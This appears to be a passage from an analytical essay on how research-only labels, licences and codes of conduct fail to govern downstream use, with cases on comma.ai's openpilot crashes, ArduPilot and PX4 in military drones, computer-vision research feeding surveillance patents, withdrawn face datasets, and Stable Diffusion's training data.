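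The notice works only if people read it and act on it, as with the research-only labels on some generative models. Comma's customers have little reason to do so. The company sells a $999 device, the comma four, with the slogan "hands free driving for the car you already have". Comma supports more than 350 car models and reports more than 30,000 cars on the road and about 415 million miles driven.

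*NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA has noticed the contrast between comma's advertising and its instructions. The agency quotes comma's promises of a 15-minute installation and hours of driving without intervention, while the instructions require an alert driver who can take over at any moment.

The word "research" is partly accurate, because openpilot uploads driving data by default and comma uses it to train better models. But the customers who supply that data are driving on public roads, among people who have not agreed to take part.

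### The safety work that comma took on

Comma has done much of the safety work that it disclaims in its notice. Its software limits how sharply the car can steer, accelerate or brake, so that the driver has time to react to a mistake. Drivers can take back control by pressing a pedal or the cancel button. A camera monitors the driver, and the device sounds an alert if it detects distraction or sleep.

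According to comma's help page *What is openpilot?*, the device works only as a dashcam in a car it does not recognise as a supported model. Comma also sends updates over the internet, so it can repair a fault in cars already on the road. For testing, ten devices in a closet continuously replay recorded drives, and comma runs further tests on the board that connects the device to the car. A replay can reveal a software crash or a strange steering command, but not how other drivers would respond, because the recorded traffic does not react to the software.

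The braking limit protects people from one hazard at some cost in another. A car moving at speed $v$ with constant deceleration $a$ stops within a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 metres per second (about 67 mph), an emergency stop at 8 m/s² takes about 56 metres. If the software could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², a value chosen here for illustration, the car would need about 129 metres. The limit makes braking for a false alarm less dangerous for the car behind, but the software has to detect a stopped vehicle much earlier.

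Comma's website warns that a stationary vehicle in the same lane can impair openpilot's cruise control, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report. openpilot is supposed to leave the car's own automatic emergency braking on, so in a sudden emergency the driver depends partly on equipment that comma did not make.

### Five crashes and a modified version

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of openpilot and comma's last three generations of devices, an estimated 30,000 units, after five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others. According to Lambert, NHTSA confirmed that the comma system was on or engaged in more than one of the crashes, and its early review suggested that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded" to the vehicles ahead.

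NHTSA had not established a defect when it opened this first-stage investigation. As 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) explains, a device can be switched on without controlling the car. On some models, openpilot only steers, while the factory cruise control handles following distance and braking. If a car in one of the crashes was set up this way, openpilot may not have been responsible for the failure to brake.

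One of the fatal crashes happened in Louisiana in February 2026. A Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its lights flashing, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a modified version of openpilot maintained by other developers. Such versions bypass some of the official safety limits, according to 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026).

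It is unclear whether a missing limit caused this crash. The official version of openpilot also has trouble with stopped vehicles, and NHTSA has investigated Tesla's and Ford's systems over similar collisions. But the MIT licence lets anyone remove comma's safeguards and publish the result, so passengers may be relying on software that comma has never tested.

Comma's mileage is too small to show whether openpilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Two fatal crashes in 415 million miles is about 0.5 per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.06 to 1.7 (treating crashes as independent random events). The US average for all driving, a little over 1, is within that range. The comparison is also poor because Comma's total may include miles driven with openpilot switched off, openpilot is probably used mostly on motorways, where fatal crashes are rarer per mile, and there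 may be crashes that nobody has connected to it.

### From hobby kits and a student project to military drones

ArduPilot began with hobbyists. According to It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*, Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, built an early prototype from a Lego robotics kit and launched DIYdrones.com in 2007. Anderson created ArduPilot with Jordi Muñoz and Jason Short, and volunteers around the world have since developed it. The project now puts the number of vehicles using the software at more than 1,000,000. Its long list of typical users covers farming, surveying, rescue and university research, but doesn't mention armed forces. The project does name Insitu, a Boeing company known for its military drones, among the organisations that use the software for testing and development.

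A related project began at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, when Lorenz Meier, then a master's student, recruited 14 fellow students to build a drone that could fly by computer vision. The team, Pixhawk, won an indoor flying competition in 2009 and released its software as open source. Meier's group rewrote the flight software in 2011 and named it PX4, and Pixhawk became the name of the circuit board that runs it. According to Auterion's *The story of PX4 and Pixhawk*, the group also worked with ArduPilot so that ArduPilot's software could run on the same boards. The two projects are separate but share hardware and a communication protocol.

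Meier co-founded Auterion in 2017 to develop PX4 commercially, and the company later moved into weapons. In June 2024, it announced Skynode S, a small computer for attack drones that Ukrainian forces had already used in combat (Auterion, 2024). In September 2026, Auterion and a Ukrainian partner began producing more than 5,000 combat drones near Munich under a German government order worth about €300 million (Meduza, *Germany begins mass production of attack drones for Ukraine*, 2026). Two months later, Auterion announced plans for another joint venture, with SkyFall, to build drones in Germany for Ukraine (CPM Defence Network, *Auterion und Skyfall gründen Joint Venture*, 2026).

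ETH Zurich has taken no part in the use of PX4 in Israeli and Ukrainian military drones. When Swiss broadcasters asked about it, the university called the use of its technology in war regrettable and said it had no legal way to prevent this, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss-designed software steers kamikaze drones*. It compared PX4 to the Android operating system, which phone manufacturers can adapt as they like.

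ArduPilot's best-known military use was on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small drones. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five targeted bases, one of which was not hit because the munitions exploded on the way. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the drones ran ArduPilot, and It's FOSS concluded from videos of the operation that the software handled flight paths and navigation.

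Estimates of the damage vary. Ukraine's president reportedly suggested that up to 40 bombers had blown up, while the US estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 of those destroyed, according to Hamill (2025), in *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*. 404 Media's statement that the attack "wiped out a third" of Russia's long-range bombers is therefore on the high side.

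The founders expressed more astonishment than regret. Anderson called it "crazy" that software launched from a basement 18 years earlier was destroying Russian aircraft. Short wrote, "I just wanted to make flying robots", and had never imagined such an outcome. But the project as a whole had considered weapons years before.

### What an open licence leaves ArduPilot to enforce

ArduPilot's code of conduct (2018) commits the project to "the peaceful benefit of all". Members of the development team pledge not to knowingly support or facilitate weapons that run ArduPilot. They may not modify the code for that purpose, or design, test or use such weapons, even when they are not representing the project. Maintainers can reject contributions and ban people who break these rules. The project has since instructed AI coding assistants never to generate code that supports weaponisation.

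The code of conduct binds people who choose to join the team. Everyone else only has to follow the licence, version 3 of the GNU General Public License. ArduPilot's *License (GPLv3)* tells businesses that they can use all of the code "without any authorization or involvement from our team". The licence requires companies that sell products containing ArduPilot to give customers the source code. An army that builds drones for its own use does not sell them, so it does not have to publish its changes.

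ArduPilot's developers could not easily add a ban on weapons. Under the GPL, they cannot add restrictions on use to code that others have contributed, so they would need a great many contributors to agree. Even then, copies already in circulation would keep their old terms.

Other measures exist around the licence, but each has a narrow reach:

| Measure | Whom it affects | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
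| Code of conduct | ArduPilot's development team | Help and code from the team |
| Trademark | Companies that use the name "ArduPilot" | Use of the name on a product |
| Seller's policy | Customers of one hardware company | A sale for a declared military purpose |
| Export control | Companies and people under one country's law | Some exports, if the law covers the code |

ArduPilot asks companies that put its name on a product to test the product thoroughly and support buyers afterwards, but a weapons maker can leave the name off. The drone hardware company Holybro says in its *Code of Conduct* that it will not sell its products for use in weapons or military drones. Holybro has more control than a software project because it can withhold a physical product, but the Pixhawk design is open, so a customer it turns away can look for another manufacturer. Swiss officials told broadcasters that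 open-source control software appeared to fall outside the ordinary export rules, but software usable in war was on a list of goods banned from export after Russia's 2022 invasion.

Even the ban on contributing weapons code is hard to apply. In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user expressed unease that ArduPilot can drop bags of flour or fruit, a hobby exercise that involves the same calculation as dropping a bomb. Ignoring air resistance, a drone flying at speed $v$ and height $h$ must release its load at a distance

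$$x = v\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

before the target, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 metres per second and a height of 45 metres, that is about 45 metres. The formula is the same for a life jacket. A developer replying for the team admitted that the boundary between rescue equipment and weapons can be thin, and that people had used ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts. The team could do little, the developer wrote, beyond not supporting or advertising such uses.

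### How developers learn of the harm

When openpilot fails, the people hurt are often its users or their passengers, and comma can learn of the crash in several ways. The device uploads driving data. A standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, and comma filed a report on the one in Louisiana. NHTSA also learned of crashes from a consumer complaint and by contacting the police, and it can then demand answers from comma, which has a US address.

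These channels are often slow. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from social media two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) called. In March 2026 the NTSB also criticised the lack of federal standards for this kind of system. openpilot is even harder to track because its users can install modified versions.

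Hobbyists who crash an ArduPilot drone can post its flight log on the project's forum. Armed forces have no duty to report anything to the developers, and they have good reason to keep their operations secret. Ukraine, for example, planned the June attack in secret for 18 months. The developers don't invite military reports either. When somebody asked in *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?* how the software copes with electronic warfare in Ukraine, someone replying on behalf of the project refused to discuss military matters.

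A report of the attack on the bombers would not have helped the developers much. After a car crash, programmers can check whether a software fault caused it, but ArduPilot apparently worked as designed in the attack, so there was nothing to repair.

Military users do report back when a company wants their business. Auterion developed Skynode S through hundreds of test flights and with Ukrainian customers who used it at the front. In its announcement, the company says its technology raised drones' success rates from 20% to over 90%, but it gives no figures for strikes on the wrong target. The people most likely to know about those strikes are not Auterion's customers.

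### Whether defensive use is a failure at all

Many people would say nothing went wrong in June 2025. Amanda Brock, head of the British open-source organisation OpenUK, told Hamill that Russia would have used the bombers to kill Ukrainians. She compared restricting open source because of the attack to banning knives after a stabbing. Meier says Auterion is proud to help Ukraine defend itself, and the company's code of ethics commits it not to withhold technology from liberal democracies.

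Military use of Auterion's own products isn't misuse, because Auterion intends it. ArduPilot's developers don't intend their software for military use, but their disapproval doesn't make a strike on military aircraft wrong. A country under attack can be justified in using a tool even if its makers would rather stay out of the war.

The argument justifies use by a particular user, but an open licence lets anyone use the code. Brock accepted that Russia could use ArduPilot just as well, and thought open-source developers should "make no judgement" about users and leave that to lawmakers. Swissinfo reports a US warning that the Islamic State could equip drones with PX4, and Auterion has no control over who downloads the code, although it can choose who buys its computers.

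Adam Bry, head of the American drone maker Skydio, argues that refusal makes this worse. In an interview discussed in DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026), he warned of "adverse selection", in which responsible customers respect a ban on weapons while adversaries ignore it. His argument applies especially to free code, which an adversary can use without becoming a customer. It is weaker against ArduPilot's policy, because the developers withhold their labour rather than the software, and volunteers need no further justification for declining to work on weapons.

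Their refusal leaves the safety work to others. ArduPilot includes a failsafe that can fly a vehicle back to its launch point when it loses the radio signal. This protects a hobbyist's drone and the people below it, but on an armed drone the same setting could bring live explosives back to the crew. Military designers may instead want the drone to continue to its target, which an air defence expert told Swiss broadcasters a drone with Auterion's software can do after losing contact. Somebody has to work out when such a drone should abort and test that it does. ArduPilot's code of conduct forbids its developers to do this work, and armed forces that do it rarely publish the results.

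## Computer vision papers and the surveillance patents that cite them

Companies that want a patent have to describe their invention in public, and they often cite the research behind it. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) used these citations to trace how three decades of research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, had been applied. It concluded that the field is "a foundational layer" for surveillance. The team includes Birhane, who had earlier worked with Kalluri to count how seldom influential papers mention harm. *Nature* published the study in 2025.

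### From conference papers to patents

The team collected papers published between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, and used an existing database to find the patents that cite them. A manual check suggested that more than 99% of the database's links between papers and patents were correct, and that the database included 78% of the true links. The collection contained more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents.

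Six members of the team then read 100 papers and 100 patents line by line, including the figures. They had drawn ten random pairs for each year from 2010 onwards, each a paper and a patent that cites it. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of human data that the technology extracts. Half of the documents had more than one annotator, and the annotators discussed those until they agreed.

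| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces and eyes | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Places where people live or work, such as homes and offices | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images", "objects" or similar | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

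The first four rows add up to 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents.

The team searched the whole collection for words that indicate surveillance, which the annotators had listed while reading. The annotators tested each word on ten random patents that contained it and dropped unreliable ones such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. The final list has 57 words and phrases, from "facial recognition" and "prison" to "street", "friend" and "recommend". A patent counted as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of them, and a paper counted as used in surveillance if at least one such patent cited it.

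By this measure, 50% of the 664 patent-cited papers from the 1990s led to a surveillance patent, compared with 79% of the 2,327 from the 2010s. The team left out papers from 2018 and 2019, which patent applicants had had little time to cite, so each decade covers eight years of the conference. The number of papers used in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, and the two sets of figures show where that increase came from:

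$$\frac{2327}{664} \times \frac{0.79}{0.50} \approx 3.5 \times 1.6 \approx 5.5$$

The larger factor, 3.5, is the growth in the number of papers cited by patents of any kind. Only the factor of 1.6 reflects a shift towards surveillance.

The team also looked at institutions, countries and subfields with at least ten patent-cited papers. Most of those papers led to surveillance patents at 74% of the institutions, in 83% of the countries and in 69% of the subfields. Kalluri and colleagues take this as evidence that surveillance is normal across the field rather than the work of a few rogue laboratories. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the top three producers.

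### People described as objects

Computer vision researchers call the task of finding and labelling things in a picture "object detection", and a person is one kind of object. One patent in the sample refers to "objects such as people and vehicles". The text of a paper on classifying objects never mentions people, but its first figure includes the labels "person", "people" and "person sitting" in tiny print. Another paper, on finding the most noticeable regions of an image, leaves people out of both text and figures, but its dataset includes images of people walking on a pavement.

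The word "objects" extends a method to people without drawing attention to them, so a search for limitations or future work would find no sentence about them. A reviewer who reads only the text might also accept that the paper has no direct path to a harmful use. An explicit scope statement, by contrast, lets readers see what a paper leaves out. Any factory could tell from Kim and colleagues' scope statement that formal certification remained to be done.

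Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, called the usage literally dehumanising in an interview for 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, and argued that it makes it easier to separate a method from its effects on people. Kalluri added that patent lawyers had made a concerted effort to establish the convention. There is also an innocent reason for the general word, which is technically accurate because a detector can learn to find people in much the same way as it learns to find chairs. The word can still leave readers uninformed, and it doesn't reveal what the authors intended.

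The team supports this finding with examples rather than a count, so it is unclear how common the practice is. In the statement from Trinity College Dublin, Birhane goes further and argues that the field's language has increasingly adapted to hide surveillance. The team's own comparison of paper titles fits poorly with this, because it suggests that researchers have become more open in their titles about studying people. Words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of titles in the 1990s, and "action" and "person" were typical in the 2010s.

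Some authors also name surveillance uses openly in the text. One paper in the sample lists "people monitoring in public areas" among its applications. Surveillance is then an intended use, so a paragraph about misuse by malicious users would not cover it.

### What a citing patent can show

Published criticism of the study is hard to find, but people were already arguing about how broadly to define surveillance. When Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, called AI a surveillance technology, Castro replied in *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology* (2023) that privacy advocates had coined the term to denigrate certain products and had defined it far too broadly. Castro was not writing about Kalluri and colleagues, but the objection applies to them because they define surveillance at its most general as gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people.

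That definition includes a car that detects pedestrians. When 404 Media brought up self-driving cars, co-author Luca Soldaini pointed out that the cars record people without their consent and that police have requested the footage. This is a good reason to worry about stored video but a weaker reason to count pedestrian detection as surveillance, because a car can detect pedestrians without keeping the recording, and they are in more danger from a car that can't detect them.

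CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a narrower category, "visual surveillance research", which covers algorithms, such as facial recognition, that could be used to surveil individuals or groups. CSET notes that even these have many benign applications, such as tagging friends in photos. Kalluri and colleagues' table does not distinguish policing from photo tagging or gesture control. They describe uses ranging from targeted advertising to border patrol, but found that papers and patents discussed uses less consistently than types of data.

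The word search is broader still. A patent for a game controlled by gestures could qualify through the word "hand", and one for a film catalogue through "recommend". Testing ten patents per word also leaves room for error, because even if all ten were good matches, up to about 26% of the patents containing that word could be bad matches (a one-sided 95% bound).

Counting by paper raises the share further, because a single matching patent is enough. In the preprint, the team counts more than 11,000 surveillance patents, which is roughly half of the patents collected. If a share $q$ of patents contains a listed word and $k$ patents cite a paper, the chance that at least one of them matches is

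$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

if the patents are independent. With $q = 0.48$, this is 48% for a paper that one patent cites and 86% for a paper that three cite. So 79% of papers can lead to surveillance patents when only about half of the patents qualify. The same effect could produce majorities at most institutions even if they had no norm in common. It could also distort the trend over time, although in which direction is unclear: newer papers may attract more patents per year, but older ones have had longer to collect them.

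The search also misses patents, because its word list leaves out "police" and the software could read only the abstracts of some patents. The annotators found human data in 86% of the patents they read by hand, a much larger share than the search flagged in the full collection, though the two sets cover different years. Kalluri and colleagues therefore call their counts lower bounds, which is reasonable if one accepts their definition of surveillance. Someone who uses the word to mean only policing and border control would need a different count. The team has released its code, so other researchers could repeat the search with a shorter word list.

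Companies also patent inventions that they never sell, and their lawyers have a reason to list every use they can think of, to keep the patent broad. Kalluri and colleagues consider patents reliable because their writers must be willing to defend them as accurate, but this is a better reason to trust a patent's description of how an invention works than its list of possible uses. One patent in the sample mentions automated patrol of the US-Canada border, but this doesn't show whether any border agency bought the system. A patent may also cite a paper only to acknowledge earlier work. But a security agency can use published research without patenting anything, so some of the uses that matter most may not appear in patents.

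The annotators read only papers with at least one citing patent, so 90% is not the share for computer vision as a whole. Some coverage left this out. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* ran the press release about the *Nature* paper with the headline claim that most computer vision research "is for spying on people", but the study supports neither the word "most" nor the phrase "for spying".

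In 71 of the 100 annotated papers, the technology targeted human bodies or body parts, so the researchers could hardly argue that its use on people was unforeseeable. They could have tested whether their methods made more errors for some groups of people, or described what consent the methods' use would require, without knowing who would later cite them.

### Companies that sponsor the conferences

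Links can also be sought among conference sponsors. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) listed 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored CVPR or the two other main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They checked each sponsor's website, searched the web for its name together with words such as "military", and consulted six databases of arms and surveillance companies. They found military ties for 136 sponsors and surveillance ties for another 70, together 44% of the list. About 30% of the sponsors with such ties did not advertise them.

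The 44% figure measures something different from what the patent study measures. A conglomerate with one defence contract counts the same as a missile manufacturer, and neither has necessarily used any paper from the conference. Garcia and Katirai acknowledge that their data show a correlation and can't establish that sponsorship leads to particular weapons or surveillance systems.

One of Garcia and Katirai's cases is a contest held by a conference workshop in 2020 to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour. It drew 151 participants. AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company, provided the prize money (€1,000 for first place and €500 each for second and third) and helped to label the images. Garcia and Katirai report that AnyVision's main clients include Israeli authorities and that its systems are in use across the Occupied Palestinian Territory.

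Face recognition is often less accurate for people who are not white, so a company that monitors Arab communities has a commercial interest in fairness research. Garcia and Katirai do not trace any of the contest's methods to AnyVision's products. Still, the case complicates the usual advice to reduce bias, which is among the most common concerns in impact statements. Reducing bias protects people from false matches, but it also helps a surveillance system identify the people it monitors more accurately.

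### Datasets that stayed in use after their withdrawal

Researchers release datasets as well as methods, and some have later tried to withdraw a dataset. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) traces three datasets of images of people. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), from 2007, contains faces from news articles. MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft researchers released in 2016, has about 10 million images of supposed celebrities. DukeMTMC, also from 2016, contains video of people on Duke University's campus.

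The papers described very different intended uses. The LFW paper mentioned only the study of face recognition. The Microsoft team expected its work to apply to "a wide range of real scenarios". The Duke team designed its performance measures for applications such as "sports, security, or surveillance".

In 2019 outside investigators and journalists reported that many of the Microsoft "celebrities" were fairly ordinary people, that the people in both newer datasets had not given consent, and that companies tied to mass surveillance had used the data in research papers. The creators took both datasets down that April. Microsoft told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over", and one of the Duke creators apologised for breaking the university's ethics guidelines.

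To see whether the withdrawals worked, Peng and colleagues collected papers that cited the datasets or their derivatives, meaning modified versions of the data and models trained on it. They then read a sample:

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers sampled | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 | 152 |
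| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 | not withdrawn |

The samples for the two withdrawn datasets cover about a fifth of the papers, so the true totals for 2020 were probably around 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan had earlier counted at least 135 papers that used the Duke data and came out after its withdrawal. Some papers may report experiments that were finished before the data was withdrawn. The counts end in 2020 and cover published research, not use in products.

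Much of the continued use was through derivatives. Peng and colleagues traced 72 of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC in 2020 to derivatives, mostly to a set of cropped images for recognising the same person on different cameras. Two derivatives containing the original images remained available after the Duke team closed its website, and copies of the whole Microsoft dataset were still on two file-sharing sites. Neither team had clearly told people to stop using the data, and both had removed the official copy of the licence, so users could no longer easily check the terms.

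The licences had been weak to begin with. Microsoft allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of 21 code repositories offering models trained on its images released the models under licences that permit commercial use. On discussion sites, Peng and colleagues found people who assumed that a dataset's terms do not carry over to trained models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". They call this evidence anecdotal and do not judge whether the practice is legal. The Duke licence also banned commercial use, but such a ban does not cover surveillance by a police force, which is not a commercial user.

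In 2019, 12 years after LFW's release, its creators added a disclaimer to the website warning against using the dataset to conclude that an algorithm is suitable for any commercial purpose. The disclaimer had no legal force, and companies were by then using LFW heavily to test their products. Only 3 of the 38 results added to the website before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016.

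Peng and colleagues want dataset creators to keep tracking how people use their datasets and update the terms, or to decide on each access request when the risk is high. They also want conferences to require authors to check whether a dataset has been withdrawn. They argue that people who are not to blame for a harm may still be well placed to prevent it. Dataset creators who spoke to them objected that their work already gets little credit, and that having to look after a dataset for years could discourage people from making one.

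## Image and voice generators released for research only

The Duke and Microsoft datasets stayed in use after their creators withdrew them. An image or speech generator usually involves more groups than a dataset does. One group collects training data, another develops a method, a third trains a model, and companies build applications on it. Any of them can attach a research-only label, but the label only remains effective if the next group reads it and passes it on. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, has public documents for each of these steps.

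### From a dataset to a public generator in five months

LAION, a non-profit research organisation, released LAION-5B on 31 March 2022. It is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. The announcement, *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), recommended the list for research and advised against using it for "ready-to-go industrial products", because research on the safety of large models was still in progress. But LAION released the list under a Creative Commons licence that "poses no particular restriction", so the advice had no legal force, much like openpilot's research notice.

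Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) give a stronger warning in the dataset's own paper, *LAION-5B*. They write that preparing the data for widespread use "goes beyond the scope of a single research paper" and, in an appendix, that "under no circumstance" should anyone put a model into production using the data as it is. However, the paper came out in October 2022, about two months after the public release of Stable Diffusion, which it cites as evidence that the dataset is useful. Stability AI, whose computers trained Stable Diffusion, had sponsored the dataset, so it almost certainly knew of the earlier advice.

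The method came from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time, which takes a lot of computing on full-size images. Rombach and colleagues compress the image first, run the diffusion on the compressed version and then expand the result. Stable Diffusion turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each into a 64 by 64 grid with four values per cell, so it handles far fewer numbers:

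$$\frac{512 \times 512 \times 3}{64 \times 64 \times 4} = 48$$

Because of this saving, the model can run on a home computer with a good graphics card. Rombach and colleagues called image generators "a double-edged sword" in their section on societal impact. They wrote that cheaper training and use would give more people access to the technology but would also make it easier to spread manipulated images, and that deepfakes disproportionately affect women. They proposed no safeguard. Rombach and a co-author, Patrick Esser, went on to lead the development of Stable Diffusion, so the people who made the next decision already knew about these risks.

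In August 2022 Stability AI first gave Stable Diffusion to researchers, just over a thousand of them according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). They received the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) "for research purposes only", under a licence that banned passing them on. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the company was already testing the model with more than 10,000 beta testers, who were making 1.7 million images a day.

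*Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) replaced the research-only licence with one dated 22 August for the public release. The new licence allows commercial use but bans uses including exploiting minors, harassing people and giving medical advice. Anyone who redistributes the model has to pass these bans on. The developers also added a filter for explicit images and an invisible watermark. In the README, they still called the weights "research artifacts" and advised against using them in products without further safety mechanisms.

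| Release | What the developers advised | What the licence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B, March 2022 | Research, no finished products | Any use of the list of links |
| Stable Diffusion for researchers, August 2022 | Academic research | Research only, no passing on |
| Stable Diffusion for everyone, August 2022 | Research, no products without more safeguards | Commercial use, apart from the banned purposes |

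CompVis, the research group behind Stable Diffusion's method, repeated LAION's advice in its model card, the description that developers publish with a model. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* warns that LAION-5B "is not fit for product use" without additional safety measures, and says the model is "intended for research purposes only". But its examples of research include making artworks and "applications in educational or creative tools", so a company selling a drawing app could claim to comply with the card. The developers took the section on misuse from another model's card and noted that it applied in the same way to theirs.

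Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* does not repeat the research label or LAION's advice. It makes users responsible for ethical and legal use, notes that they can readily adjust the safety filter, and refers them to the model card for its limitations. It also invites them to try DreamStudio, an image-generation application.

The label did reach some of the businesses that offer the model. DeepInfra, a commercial hosting service, repeats the words "research purposes only" on its page for a later version. CompVis' page on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, lists two apps for running the model, Draw Things and DiffusionBee, above the same label. Someone who uses the model through an app may never see the model card. The page showed 69,003 downloads in a month in mid-2026, but that count doesn't separate research from other uses.

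### Illegal images in the training data

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes hundreds of known images. Fortune (2023) reported more than 3,200 suspected images, and 404 Media (2024) reported that about a third of the suspected cases had outside confirmation.

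Earlier checks had missed the illegal material. LAION had run an automatic filter for illegal content before the release. Schuhmann and colleagues report that the University of Washington's human subjects research office considered a review unnecessary, since the data was public and the researchers did not intervene with the people in it. The NeurIPS ethics review found no serious ethical issues. Neither body would normally search billions of links for illegal material, so their decisions were little evidence that the data contained none.

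LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December, which LAION (2023) described as a temporary measure to make sure the data was safe before republishing it. It later complained that it had learned of the report from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because earlier notice would have let LAION remove the links sooner, but removing them would not have changed the copies that other people already had.

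Eight months later, LAION published a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. According to LAION (2024), the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with fingerprints of the images in its dataset, without having to open any of the suspected links. It removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 that Stanford had identified, and kept about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the method finds only images already on a list, so it can't rule out others.

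It is unclear who paid for this work. LAION describes itself as a non-profit with limited resources. The partners it credits are child-protection organisations, Stanford and Human Rights Watch, which reported links to children's private information, and none is a company that had built a product on the data.

LAION now recommends that anyone collecting data from the web check it against such lists. Doing this before the 2022 release would probably have caught many of the links. The dataset's creators could have run this safety-critical check themselves, although they would have needed the cooperation of organisations that hold the lists.

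LAION could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. It urged them to delete or clean the old dataset, and later published data that helps them find and remove the affected entries. But cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing such image generators "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Runway, a company that had helped develop Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024. Version 1.1, which was trained on the English part of LAION-5B, was still there two years later.

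### What happens to licence terms and model cards

The CreativeML licence relies on developers to pass its bans on to their own users. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the licences of 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and of 140,000 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive clauses and released their software under permissive terms.

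That figure covers many kinds of restriction, some of which may have nothing to do with safety. It also measures only licence terms, not how people behave, so a developer who dropped a ban on harassment may have no users who harass anyone. Comparing licences can also undercount lost restrictions, because it would not detect the loss of a research-only label in a README or model card. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype tool that encodes almost 200 clauses and can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. It could help a careful developer keep the right terms, but it cannot make users obey them.

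Licence terms can also change when developers derive one model from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of models on Hugging Face with those of the models derived from them. Google's licence for Gemma, a family of language models, bans certain uses. Developers who changed this licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such bans. The study suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs the threat of legal enforcement, although licence records alone cannot show why a developer switched.

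Many models have no model card that could carry a research-only label. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 of them, or 42.8%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers had often left sections of the cards empty, though the most downloaded models tended to have longer cards.

A smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), checked 100 cards for 11 kinds of information. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its test measures and the computing power it needs, but only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's workings. The study reports that roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses but also lists this category among those below 50%, so the exact figure is doubtful. Either way, a large share of cards lack the section where a user would look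 for uses to avoid.

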